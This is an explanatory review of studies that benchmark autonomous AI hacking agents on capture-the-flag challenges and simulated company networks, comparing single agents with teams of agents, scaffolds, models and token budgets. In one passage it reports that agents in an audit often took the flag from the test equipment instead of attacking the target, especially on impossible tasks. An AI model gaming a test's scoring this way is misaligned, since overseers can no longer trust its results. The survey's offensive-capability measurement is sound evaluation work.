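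Five of the GPT-5 version's 11 reports were wrong or duplicates, compared with two of the mixed version's 11 and two of the professionals' 71, so the two versions' equal report counts don't show that they searched equally broadly. ARTEMIS once mistook a response that led back to the login page for a successful login. A CTF flag would have exposed the mistake. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, an account by the security company Irregular of tests on 2025 models, describes the same tendency to report false positives when nothing marks success. More subagents produce more candidate findings, so false positives matter more as the search gets wider.

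ARTEMIS ran only a modest number of subagents in parallel, 2.8 on average and eight at most, but this still helped it avoid forgetting leads. One of the best professionals noticed a directory server worth investigating, made a note to come back to it, and never did. ARTEMIS sent a subagent to a noteworthy target as soon as a scan found it, so it did not have to remember to return.

### ARTEMIS compared with single agents

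Lin and colleagues ran two single-agent systems, CyAgent (from the Cybench benchmark) and OpenAI's Codex, on the same network. The most useful comparison is between Codex and the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, because they use the same model and ARTEMIS's subagents are modified copies of Codex. ARTEMIS made six valid findings and Codex made four.

However, Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. Thirty such runs would fit into ARTEMIS's ten hours, but nobody tried this. Repeated runs might have matched ARTEMIS, or they might have returned the same four findings every time, which would have made the extra two good evidence for ARTEMIS's design. The study therefore shows that ARTEMIS worked for longer, but not that subagents widened the search, and it can't separate their effect from that of the task list, the fresh sessions and the triage. Lin and colleagues leave such ablations to future work.

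The other systems add little evidence about the range of strategies agents try. Claude Code and MAPTA, another multi-agent system, refused the task. Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid task structure.

Judging by the titles in the paper's full list of findings, seven of the mixed version's nine valid findings involved missing or default access controls. They were on very different systems, including a directory server, file shares, a lighting controller and a room monitor. Of the GPT-5 version's six, two were default passwords, one was an open file share, and three were weak website settings. None of these 15 findings was an SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw, while three of the ten professionals reported at least one such flaw. ARTEMIS thus seems to have covered a wide range of targets but a rather narrow range of vulnerability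 classes. This is only a guess about how it searched, because the list omits everything it tried without success.

Lin and colleagues tested the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on four vulnerabilities that professionals had found but ARTEMIS had missed. Given hints of varying strength, it found each vulnerability at least once, but it found the SQL injection only with the strongest hint. They conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising vulnerabilities than exploiting them.

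ARTEMIS also tended to report a finding and move on, the opposite of the fixation that Fang and colleagues described. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-access device, but ARTEMIS moved on after reporting some minor faults in the device and missed a critical vulnerability. This was partly because ARTEMIS cannot operate graphical interfaces. The same limitation helped it on an old server whose outdated encryption modern browsers would not accept. The professionals gave up on that server, while both versions of ARTEMIS broke in from the command line. Agents and people may therefore try different things simply because they use different tools.

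The professionals' pooled findings gave the widest coverage, with 49 different vulnerabilities, while no individual found more than 13. Most of the professionals found the same two, but nearly all the other vulnerabilities appeared in only one or two people's reports, so their attempts were more like the fresh guesses in the worked example than the repeated ones.

On Cybench, where each task is a separate exercise, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of tasks with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%. Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to chance and had not expected a gain on this benchmark. A supervisor that can send subagents to other hosts has little advantage when a task has only one host.

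### When the agent already has the right idea

Later trials on single websites suggest that newer models often don't need a wider search. Koyalwar, who presented the ProjectDiscovery audit at a security conference in 2026, tested Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and four open-weight models on 54 web targets. The agents had no source code, hints or prescribed method. In most successful runs, the agent guessed the exact vulnerability from the look of a page, without working through anything like the phases of a penetration test.

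Koyalwar then read the logs of all 54 failures (coincidentally also the number of targets). In 46 of them, the agent had attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack. In only one did the agent fail to discover the flaw. One agent worked out the whole attack but failed because one character was wrongly encoded. Another read the correct address in a file and then sent 24 requests to a different one.

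If the same held generally, spreading effort over more classes would be a mistake. Suppose the first guess in the worked example is right 90% of the time. Five tries at the same guess would succeed 87% of the time, and five fresh guesses would succeed 95% of the time. Assigning one subagent to each class would still succeed only 50% of the time, because four of the five subagents are bound to fail.

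This is nearly the opposite of what Lin and colleagues concluded about ARTEMIS. The targets probably explain much of the difference, because a flaw is easier to notice on a small practice website than on one host among 8,000. The models were also newer, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor matters. One person made these judgements, for a company blog, and an agent that briefly touched on the right flaw among many wrong ones might also count as having had the right idea.

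Combining models did extend coverage. The strongest open model, Kimi K3, solved 45 of the 54 targets, and the other three open models together solved seven more. The gain may come from the extra runs rather than from different ideas, since four runs tend to solve more targets than one, even with the same model. A fair comparison would need four runs of Kimi K3. Even if the four models together outperformed those four runs, another model may have succeeded with the same idea and better execution, because most failures came after a correct guess.

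The audit also found that half of the solves departed from the intended path. Some used a different exploit from the one the challenge's author intended, and some took the flag from the test equipment instead of the target. Agents did this most on impossible tasks, where they could neither succeed nor give up and so looked for something else to attack. A measure that rewarded any different approach would count this as breadth.

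### What researchers have measured

Researchers have measured how many attempts agents make and how often they change course. Teams of subagents make more attempts, and PentestGPT v2 backtracked more than its predecessor, though not necessarily because of its planner. Erdem measured variety between runs, but only for single agents.

The evidence on whether agents attack a wider range of targets is indirect. ARTEMIS sent subagents after new targets as scans revealed them, and its findings came from many kinds of device, but the published results do not include the number of hosts each system attacked. Whether agents try more classes of vulnerability can only be inferred from their successes. HPTSA's extra successes might mean that it tried more classes or that it made more attempts at the same ones.

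A better test would keep the model and scaffold fixed and switch one component on and off. *Big Enough to Break Out* does this with a "coverage memory" in each of two versions of PentestGPT. However, it measures overall success, partial progress and efficiency, and an agent could improve on all three while testing the same classes as before. Testing whether delegation widens the search would require recording every class that an agent tests, with and without subagents, and giving the single agent enough fresh runs to use the same budget.

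## One agent against many under the same conditions

Most results so far come from developers who tested their own system against rivals they set up themselves, sometimes on different models. Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source attack frameworks and two general coding agents on the same model and the same challenges, then read the logs to find out why runs succeeded or failed. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of subagents or planning, because the frameworks also differ in nearly everything else. But it shows how teams of agents fail in practice, and that a single agent is hard to beat on short web attacks.

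### The test and its scoring

In the main test, every system ran on DeepSeek v3.2, an open model. The researchers chose 22 of the 104 XBOW challenges and left out puzzles with no practical relevance. Each system attempted each challenge twice from a clean start, for a total of 660 runs. More than 15 people spent over four months reading the more than 1,500 logs from these runs and some follow-up experiments.

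A run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct flag. A success earned 2 points on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one. With nine easy, nine medium and four hard challenges, and two runs of each, the maximum score is

2 × (9 × 2 + 9 × 3 + 4 × 5) = 130

The systems had the same model and targets but not the same computing budget. Frameworks with a default limit on the number of steps kept it, and the researchers set a limit for the rest. "Multi-agent" again covers more than delegation, since Peng and colleagues call any model role an agent if it has its own instructions, context window and power to decide.

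### The ranking

The table converts the points for each difficulty level into numbers of successful runs.

| System | Agents in practice | Plan | Easy (of 18) | Medium (of 18) | Hard (of 8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Several | Linear | 18 | 14 | 2 | 88 |
| LuaN1ao | Several | Graph | 13 | 14 | 3 | 83 |
| XBow-Comp | One | Linear | 17 | 11 | 2 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | Several | Linear | 14 | 13 | 2 | 77 |
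| Kimi CLI, plain | One | – | 17 | 11 | 1 | 72 |
| Claude Code, plain | One | – | 14 | 12 | 1 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | One | Linear | 17 | 8 | 2 | 68 |
| CyberStrike | One | Linear | 14 | 9 | 0 | 55 |
| newmapta | Several | Linear | 15 | 8 | 0 | 54 |
| H-Pentest | Several | Linear | 12 | 8 | 0 | 48 |
| Cruiser | Several | Linear | 9 | 8 | 0 | 42 |
| CHYing | Several | Linear | 11 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| sub-agent-autopt | Several | Linear | 9 | 3 | 1 | 32 |
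| VulnBot | Several | Graph | 9 | 3 | 0 | 27 |
| PentestGPT, adapted | Several | Tree | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Systems with several agents took the top two places and the bottom seven. They averaged 51 points, compared with 68 for the five systems that ran as one agent.

Two of those five could use a second agent but never did. CyberStrike has one that summarises long histories, but no run grew long enough to trigger it. XBow-Comp can start a subagent, but DeepSeek never started one. These two and Tinyctfer are the three single-agent designs in the top six of the 13 frameworks.

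The two plain coding agents had only a short prompt and general tools, and both outscored nine of the 13 purpose-built frameworks. Two of the frameworks run on top of these same agents, so they can be compared fairly closely with the plain versions. XBow-Comp, which adds a security prompt and reference material to Moonshot AI's Kimi CLI, scored five points more than plain Kimi CLI. Tinyctfer, which runs on Claude Code, scored one point less than plain Claude Code.

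Judging from the logs, Tinyctfer's additions may have failed to help partly because it makes the model write a Python script to test each idea. Plain Claude Code can send a request with a single command and read the reply. In one challenge, Tinyctfer recorded only that the site had blocked an attempt, while the plain agent kept the site's error message, which showed what the filter was rejecting.

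The single agents' higher average may be mostly due to well-made software, so it doesn't establish that one agent is better than several. Four of the five single-agent systems run on Kimi CLI or Claude Code, products that companies have spent a lot of effort refining. CyberStrike is the only one of the five whose developers built the whole agent themselves, and it scored 55, one point above newmapta.

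With only two runs per challenge, scores also depend a lot on chance. Suppose a system solves each of five medium challenges half the time and always gets the same result on the other 17. Its score would vary between repeats of the whole test with a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. CTFSOLVER and LuaN1ao are 5 points apart, the value of one success on a hard challenge, so their order is weak evidence that one is better. The gap between 88 and 27 is far too large for this variation to explain.

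### How the teams went wrong

Several multi-agent systems had agents that hardly took part. CHYing has one executor that writes attack scripts and another with standard security tools. Its lead agent uses the script writer by default and rarely called the other, so the tools got little use.

CHYing also shows how a team of agents designed to explore several paths can in effect follow only one. Its planner usually proposed two plans and rated its confidence in each, but the agent in charge often just took the one with the higher rating.

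H-Pentest has the opposite problem, too many planners. One sets the overall direction, another adjusts it during the attack, and a third improves individual attack attempts. The executor can receive suggestions from all three at the same stage. The logs show conflicts between these suggestions, and the executor sometimes followed one planner's suggestions too closely.

In sub-agent-autopt, a planner hands tasks to an executor. When the executor failed, it returned too little information for the planner to learn from, so the planner often assigned nearly the same task again. D-CIPHER also risks losing information through summaries, but in sub-agent-autopt this loss caused extensive repetition. Sub-agent-autopt's only success on a hard challenge took about 800 tool calls.

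Some failures were unrelated to teamwork and could have occurred in any scaffold. VulnBot sometimes hung because it ran a command that waited for input it could not provide. In one sub-agent-autopt run, the model wrote a placeholder in the format of a flag, and the scaffold mistook it for the real flag and ended the run. Such faults lower a system's score just as a badly designed hierarchy does, and the total scores don't separate the two causes.

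### Parallel solvers in CTFSOLVER

CTFSOLVER uses several agents that need little coordination. An explorer agent looks over the site and suggests possible attacks. The scaffold then runs several solvers in parallel, all with the same configuration, giving each a different suggestion to start from and a limit of 30 steps. When one solver finds the flag, the scaffold stops the others.

On the practice web shop, one solver might work on the login form while another tests the list of past orders, so neither would have to backtrack. The solvers exchange little information, so not much can get lost. Peng and colleagues describe this stage as closer to several single agents in parallel than to a tightly coupled team.

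CTFSOLVER's score may therefore come as much from extra attempts as from the explorer's suggestions. Testing a version whose solvers all start from the same instruction would help separate the two effects, but the comparison did not include one.

CTFSOLVER also has a store of ready-made exploits, which it runs against every page it finds. One of them targets a published vulnerability in the Apache web server that is the basis of an easy challenge. The 15 systems made 30 runs at this challenge. Only eight succeeded, and in 17 others the system identified the vulnerability but could not fully exploit it. CTFSOLVER succeeded in both of its runs, which the researchers attribute to the stored exploit.

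In a follow-up test of six frameworks with their stored knowledge removed, CTFSOLVER's score fell from 88 to 84 and LuaN1ao's rose from 83 to 90, reversing the order of the top two. LuaN1ao had used its stored knowledge in only half of its runs, and for at most a tiny share of its tool calls, so some of its seven-point rise is probably due to chance.

Cruiser improved the most, from 42 to 57. Its store included example passwords, and the agent kept trying variations on them at login pages. Without the examples, it found the right login details by itself. The material a scaffold supplies can thus cause an agent to fixate, even if the model would otherwise have looked further.

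### Shared records in LuaN1ao

LuaN1ao's agents work together much more closely. They share two graphs that any of them can read and change, so they don't have to rely on another agent's summary to learn what has happened. One graph lists the tasks and their dependencies, and the other records what the agents have found and what each finding implies. After each step, a reviewing agent works out why the step succeeded or failed, and the planner changes the task graph accordingly.

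When LuaN1ao gets stuck, it can also try to widen its search by calling a tool that prompts the model for new hypotheses about how to attack the target. These calls made up 11% to 20% of its tool calls in successful runs. LuaN1ao had the most successes on hard challenges, but its lead was small, with three out of eight compared with two for four other frameworks. The researchers suggest only that the tool may have contributed, and they did not test the system without it.

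A challenge that requires combining several flaws gives a better idea of what the shared record does. None of the systems solved it in both runs. The researchers sorted the 30 runs by how far they got:

- In 10 runs, the system did not find all the flaws.
- In 11, it found them but failed to use them together.
- In four, it began to combine them but made a mistake on the way.
- In five, it completed the attack.

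LuaN1ao and SickHackShark each succeeded once. SickHackShark keeps notes on its findings, and the scaffold adds them to the model's input at every step. In their failed runs, both systems had also recorded that the flaws had to be combined, but LuaN1ao had misidentified the site's programming language and SickHackShark mistook its own test text for the flag. Peng and colleagues conclude that an explicit record helps agents combine flaws more reliably.

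The logs support this, but the success rates don't, because CTFSOLVER and the two plain coding agents, none of which keeps a comparable record, also succeeded once each. The researchers call CTFSOLVER's success closer to a coincidence, because one solver had uploaded a file and another, stuck on a different flaw, happened to pick up that clue. But running several solvers in parallel makes such accidents more likely. Two runs per system are too few to tell which method would succeed more often.

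### Linear, tree and graph plans

Peng and colleagues expect agents to recover from dead ends better with trees and graphs than with linear plans. They also warn that false entries in a graph can mislead later planning.

The scores show no clear advantage for either structure. LuaN1ao and VulnBot both use graphs but scored 83 and 27. PentestGPT, which uses a tree, came last with 18, and CTFSOLVER came first with a linear plan. PentestGPT's score provides little evidence about its original design, because the version tested was adapted to run without a human. That version was also not PentestGPT v2, which uses formulas to choose between branches.

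The planner's initial knowledge seems to have mattered more than the plan's structure. CHYing begins with a fixed script that collects information about the site but doesn't look for hidden directories, so the first plan can't include them. In some cases, newmapta planned before it had learned much about the target and produced general steps, such as finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, that could just as well have been in the prompt. In CTFSOLVER and SickHackShark, an agent explores the target before writing the plan, and the researchers found useful advice in most of these plans.

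A plan also has to change as results come in. VulnBot makes a new graph for each of its three phases (gathering information, scanning and exploitation), but it runs the phases in a fixed order. If it misses a page in the first phase, it can't recover that page by revising the graph in the third.

In Cruiser, a reviewing agent proposes the next four steps, but the executor usually carries out only the first before the reviewer proposes four more. The transcript fills with slightly different versions of the same plan, so more frequent planning gives the agent more text to read but hardly any new ideas.

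### Memory and token use

Peng and colleagues consider memory the main factor separating good frameworks from bad ones. Tool outputs are long, so agents eventually have to shorten the transcript, and several systems did this badly. H-Pentest started summarising once its context exceeded 6,400 tokens, when much of what it had found was still vague clues that a summary could easily drop. CHYing kept only the last ten messages. Both tended to lose their reconnaissance findings.

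Writing information down didn't help unless the agent read it again. Tinyctfer's model often wrote notes, but it read them in only two runs. In one, it read them at the end to summarise its work, and in the other, they led it to repeat a failing line of attack. CHYing has a tool for storing successful findings, but it was never connected to any of the agents. Cruiser checks for findings worth saving only every sixth round, so it misses most of them.

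CTFSOLVER avoids much of the problem without compressing its memory, because each solver has a narrow task and stops after 30 steps. The short runs also keep down the number of tokens per call. On the medium challenges it solved, CTFSOLVER made 111 model calls on average and XBow-Comp made 47, yet both used about 1.5 million tokens. A single agent resends its growing transcript to the model at each step, so its later calls use many more tokens. In the paper's example, two consecutive calls use 21,000 tokens early in a run and 81,000 later.

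Splitting the work can therefore be worth the extra calls, but it isn't always. In SickHackShark, the tool descriptions alone use about 7,000 tokens, which the scaffold may resend with every call. The agents also write long reports and read them back into their contexts. LuaN1ao took about 54 minutes per success on medium challenges, compared with 15 minutes for XBow-Comp.

These averages cover only successful runs. They favour systems that give up early or solve only the easier challenges, and they leave out the cost of failed runs, which a customer would also pay.

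### What the ranking can't show

HPTSA's ablations removed one part of a system at a time, whereas the frameworks here differ in their prompts, tools, memory, stored knowledge, step limits and general quality all at once. We might learn what LuaN1ao's shared graphs contribute by having its agents exchange ordinary summaries instead, but not by comparing LuaN1ao with CHYing. The explanations drawn from the logs are plausible, and some are nearly certain (a memory tool can't help if no agent can reach it), but the scores don't measure how much each fault reduced performance.

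Running every framework on the same model removes a major source of unfairness but introduces a smaller one, because developers write prompts and set limits with particular models in mind. DeepSeek may therefore suit some frameworks better than others. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, XBow-Comp did start using its subagent on a few of the harder challenges.

The tasks also favour a single agent. Each is a short exercise on one website, where finding a flaw, adjusting the attack and reading the reply are closely connected. Only four challenges are hard, and the 15 systems together solved them in 14 of 120 runs. The totals would therefore barely reflect any advantage teams have in long attacks, and couldn't reflect one in moving between hosts.

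He and colleagues add that pass-or-fail scores can't distinguish better reasoning from adaptation to a particular test. For example, CTFSOLVER's stored exploit would be useful against any server with that vulnerability, but it doesn't show whether parallel solvers are a good idea.

### A controlled study outside security

The missing kind of experiment exists for other tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same and varied the model and the way agents work together. They compared five arrangements:

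- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without checking them or choosing between them.
- **Centralised:** one agent divides up the work, directs the others and checks their results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task as equals over several rounds.
- **Hybrid:** one agent directs the others, who can also talk to each other.

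The centralised arrangement is the closest to delegation. The study tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each member of a team had fewer steps than the single agent, to keep the budgets equal.

| Benchmark | Average single-agent score | Change with several agents |
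|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | Over 45% for most models | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | Not given here | −19% to +2% |

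The changes are relative to the single agent's score. For example, the centralised arrangement raised the financial score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 81%.

Transcripts from the two extreme cases help explain the results. In the financial tasks, several agents could research regulation and other parts of a company's situation at the same time, while a single agent searched one source after another and covered less. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to make an object in a few steps that depend on each other. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

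Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to lower the score once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They also conclude that splitting the budget among agents does more harm on tasks with many tools, and that a central agent that checks the others' work limits the damage from their errors.

For this last rule, the paper reports that errors multiply 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures estimate, from the transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the teams failed. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

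The rules are also less firm than they sound. On the office tasks, the decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent that scored 63%, while on the Minecraft tasks every team did much worse than a single agent that scored 57%. The type of task therefore mattered more than the starting score. The researchers attribute the centralised teams' loss on Terminal-Bench partly to the benchmark having only two tools, which is hard to reconcile with their rule that having many tools increases the overhead of coordination. Their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in scores, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out combinations.

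The 45% rule fits the comparison of attack frameworks fairly well. Together, the two plain coding agents succeeded in 86% of their runs at easy challenges, 64% at medium ones and 13% at hard ones. Under the rule, teams should add little except on the hard challenges, and most added nothing. LuaN1ao's three successes on hard challenges are at least consistent with the rule.

These results may not carry over directly to offensive security. Only Terminal-Bench contains any security tasks, alongside system administration and machine learning, and each combination there ran on just 20 tasks. The independent teams also had no flag to show which answer was right, as agents do in a CTF. With a flag, one agent can succeed even if the others fail, which is how CTFSOLVER's solvers work. In a real penetration test, someone has to check the findings, and the warning about unchecked errors applies again.

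The fixed budget also matters, because a team that loses when its members share one agent's budget might still find more if each had a full budget, and an attacker may be willing to pay for that.

Of Kim and colleagues' findings, the contrast between parallel and sequential work probably applies best to offensive security. Scanning and attacking many unrelated hosts resembles their financial tasks, while refining one exploit step by step resembles their Minecraft tasks. That would fit both ARTEMIS's use of subagents on a large network and D-CIPHER's trouble with a task that needed one script and steady improvement. But they didn't test anything like a network of many hosts, where multiple agents should help most if this reasoning is right.

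## How much of the gain comes from the architecture, the model and the computing budget

A new team of agents may outscore an older single agent because of its design, but it also often runs on a newer model and usually uses more tokens. Kim and colleagues separated these effects by fixing the computing budget and varying the model and the arrangement of agents. Experiments on attack agents rarely do this, so we have to infer the answer from studies that each isolate one factor reasonably well.

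### Old scaffolds on new models

Deng and colleagues argue that most existing scaffolds make up for model weaknesses that are disappearing. Summaries of earlier steps helped when context windows were short. Separate roles helped models that were bad at following long instructions, and stored documentation helped models that knew little about security tools. If this is right, the choice of scaffold should matter less as models improve.

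To test this, they ran five older systems on several models. The table shows the share of XBOW challenges solved, and most figures are the best of three trials. The last column is for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, which makes the model write out more of its thinking before it acts.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 45% | 53% |
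| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 43% | 50% |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 52% | 61% |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 48% | 56% |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% | – | – |
| Bare agent | – | – | – | 54% |

With GPT-4o, the best system scored 44% higher than the worst. With GPT-5 the difference was only 22.5%, a halving that Deng and colleagues emphasise. But in percentage points the gap fell only from 12 to 9, and it was back at 11 with GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning. A relative gap shrinks whenever all scores rise by the same amount, even if the best design still solves just as many extra tasks. The worst system failed 20% more tasks than the best with GPT-4o, 18% more with GPT-5, and 28% more with GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning. Scores also varied by two or three points between trials, so the drop from 12 to 9 could easily be chance.

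The other sign of convergence is even weaker. The researchers report that the range of machines compromised, out of 13 practice machines, narrowed from 4–6 with GPT-4o to 7–8 with GPT-5. That excludes Cochise, which specialises in Active Directory and compromised four machines with either model. With Cochise included, the range widened from 4–6 to 4–8.

The bare agent is better evidence for their argument. It had only a command line and a simple prompt, and it scored 54%, while the four older systems averaged 55% on the same model. It also took eight practice machines, and they took seven to nine. In 2023, PentestGPT had beaten plain GPT-4 by eight machines to five. With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT and the bare agent both took eight. (The two tests aren't quite comparable, since human testers carried out the steps in 2023.)

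But nobody ran the bare agent with GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much these scaffolds helped on XBOW at the time. They may also make a new model perform worse, as HPTSA's documents apparently did with o3. The result is evidence that scaffolds written for older models add little to GPT-5.2, which fits the good scores of the plain coding agents in the comparison by Peng and colleagues. Other scaffolds can still help, since PentestGPT v2's tools, planner and memory together added 31 points to this same bare agent.

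Changing the model had an effect of similar size. The four older systems scored 17 to 27 points higher with GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning than with GPT-4o. Seven to nine of those points came from switching on extended reasoning, which partly reflects a larger computing budget, since the model uses more tokens on each decision. Some of the gain may also be due to memorization, because the XBOW challenges have been public since late 2024.

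### Failures that may outlast better models

Deng and colleagues think some scaffolds will remain useful as models improve. They divide the causes of their 200 failed runs into two types. Capability gaps caused 42% of the failures. In these, the agent has the right idea but can't carry it out, because it lacks a tool, gets the syntax wrong or misreads the output. Complexity barriers caused the other 58%. In these, the agent has already shown that it can use its tools, but it forgets a finding, commits too early, explores for too long, or completes the stages of an attack without connecting them.

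The mix of failures depends on the length of the attack. Capability gaps accounted for 68% of failures on XBOW's short challenges, while complexity barriers accounted for 79% on GOAD's longer attacks. This makes sense because an agent has little to remember in a short task. Koyalwar's audit of newer models on single websites similarly found that in most failures the agent had found the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack.

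Better tools seem to fix capability gaps but not other failures. When the researchers gave PentestGPT the documentation it lacked, its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%, almost level with VulnBot's. Better tools made no difference to v2's bare agent on GOAD.

The 58% figure doesn't show whether complexity barriers persist with better models, because Deng and colleagues don't break it down by model. Even a breakdown could mislead, since removing capability gaps would raise the share of complexity barriers even if their number stayed the same. The GOAD scores improved slowly with better models. The four general-purpose systems compromised no hosts with GPT-4o, one each with GPT-5, and one or two each with GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning. With only five hosts in total, these results are compatible with either a persistent barrier or steady progress.

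A better test would be to give newer models a much longer attack to carry out, in a scaffold that does very little planning for them. If complexity barriers persist regardless of the model, these agents should get stuck.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a test of this kind using The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

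*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Institute's set-up. The agent works in a ReAct-style loop. Once the transcript reaches 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaces the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. This technique, called compaction, lets a run continue far beyond the length of the context window. These details come from tests in other fields, but the researchers say the cyber tests used a nearly identical set-up, with a limit of 100 million tokens for The Last Ones. The agent is told whether it has finished but gets no feedback on its progress.

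In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solutions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 16 steps with the same token limit. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few runs, the improvement from three to six is weak evidence on its own that the newer version is better (by Fisher's exact test, two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time). But the newer version also solved a second network that the earlier one had never solved.

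These results count against the claim that long attacks defeat a simple agent whatever the model. Architecture may still matter, because compaction is itself a remedy for a full context window, and AISI didn't publish a version of the test without it. The network was also easy in some respects, since it had no defenders and the agent started with access to it.

The computing budget mattered as much as the model. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis of five models, however, the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving at a low level even with more tokens. The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off near the top, and the other three were still improving at 100 million tokens.

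### Why the shares don't add up

Some models use extra tokens better than others, so the share of an improvement that comes from the model depends on the token budget used in the test. AISI's estimates of each model's 80% time horizon on its shorter exercises are an example. This horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time.

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
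|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The horizon grows by 13 hours and 20 minutes from the top left of the table to the bottom right. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 1 hour and 20 minutes of the gain and the budget for 12 hours. If we raise the budget first, the budget accounts for 3 hours and 20 minutes and the model for 10 hours. Both calculations are correct, so each factor's share of the gain depends on which one we change first.

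Ratios are more stable. Switching to the newer models multiplies the horizon by 3 to 3.5, and using 20 times as many tokens multiplies it by 6 or 7, whichever change is made first. These estimates are rough, and ratios may not be as stable elsewhere. The scaffold would be a third factor, but AISI held it constant in these tests. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with Irregular, could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

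Budgets seem to matter more for attacks than for some other tasks. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual budget and gained only 0.3 percentage points. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they analysed were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. Comparing attack agents without accounting for their budgets is therefore particularly likely to mislead.

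### A hardened network

In December 2026, AISI published results on a harder network, Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

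Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

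A change from no successes to all successes is too large for chance, and the obvious explanation is the model. The result also bears on the two types of failure, because the Astra models apparently supplied for themselves much of the planning and tools that scaffolds like PentestGPT v2 provide. They tested their own hypotheses over many hours and built or repaired tools when they needed them.

The test does not measure how much a planner or a team would have added. No one reported running GPT-5.6 Sol with a more elaborate scaffold, which might have let it finish the range. The Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so their success rate can't show whether a different scaffold would help. AISI notes that better scaffolding could improve the results, but for these models on this network, only time and cost are left to improve.

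### Teams and token use

A team of agents normally uses more tokens than one agent, and extra tokens raise scores by themselves. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans how to answer a research question and starts subagents that search in parallel and report back. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the team uses nearly four times as many as the single agent.

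Anthropic's system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic doesn't report giving the two equal budgets, and it says such systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. This correlation doesn't prove that one agent with four times the tokens would have done as well. But when Kim and colleagues held budgets equal on a version of BrowseComp, using several agents improved performance slightly at best.

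Suppose a single agent solves a task in 40% of its runs, and a team that uses four times as many tokens solves it 70% of the time. The team looks much better. But four independent runs of the single agent use the same number of tokens and succeed at least once 87% of the time (1 − 0.6^4). Here, the team's coordination has made things worse. (This assumes that something, such as a flag, shows which run succeeded.)

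AISI's results allow a rough estimate of how large the bias is for attack agents. In its study with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, the researchers describe a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a little over 5 points per doubling, so a team with four times the tokens would gain about 11 points even if its design contributed nothing. In PentestGPT v2's ablation, planning added nine points on XBOW, but Deng and colleagues don't report how many tokens each version used.

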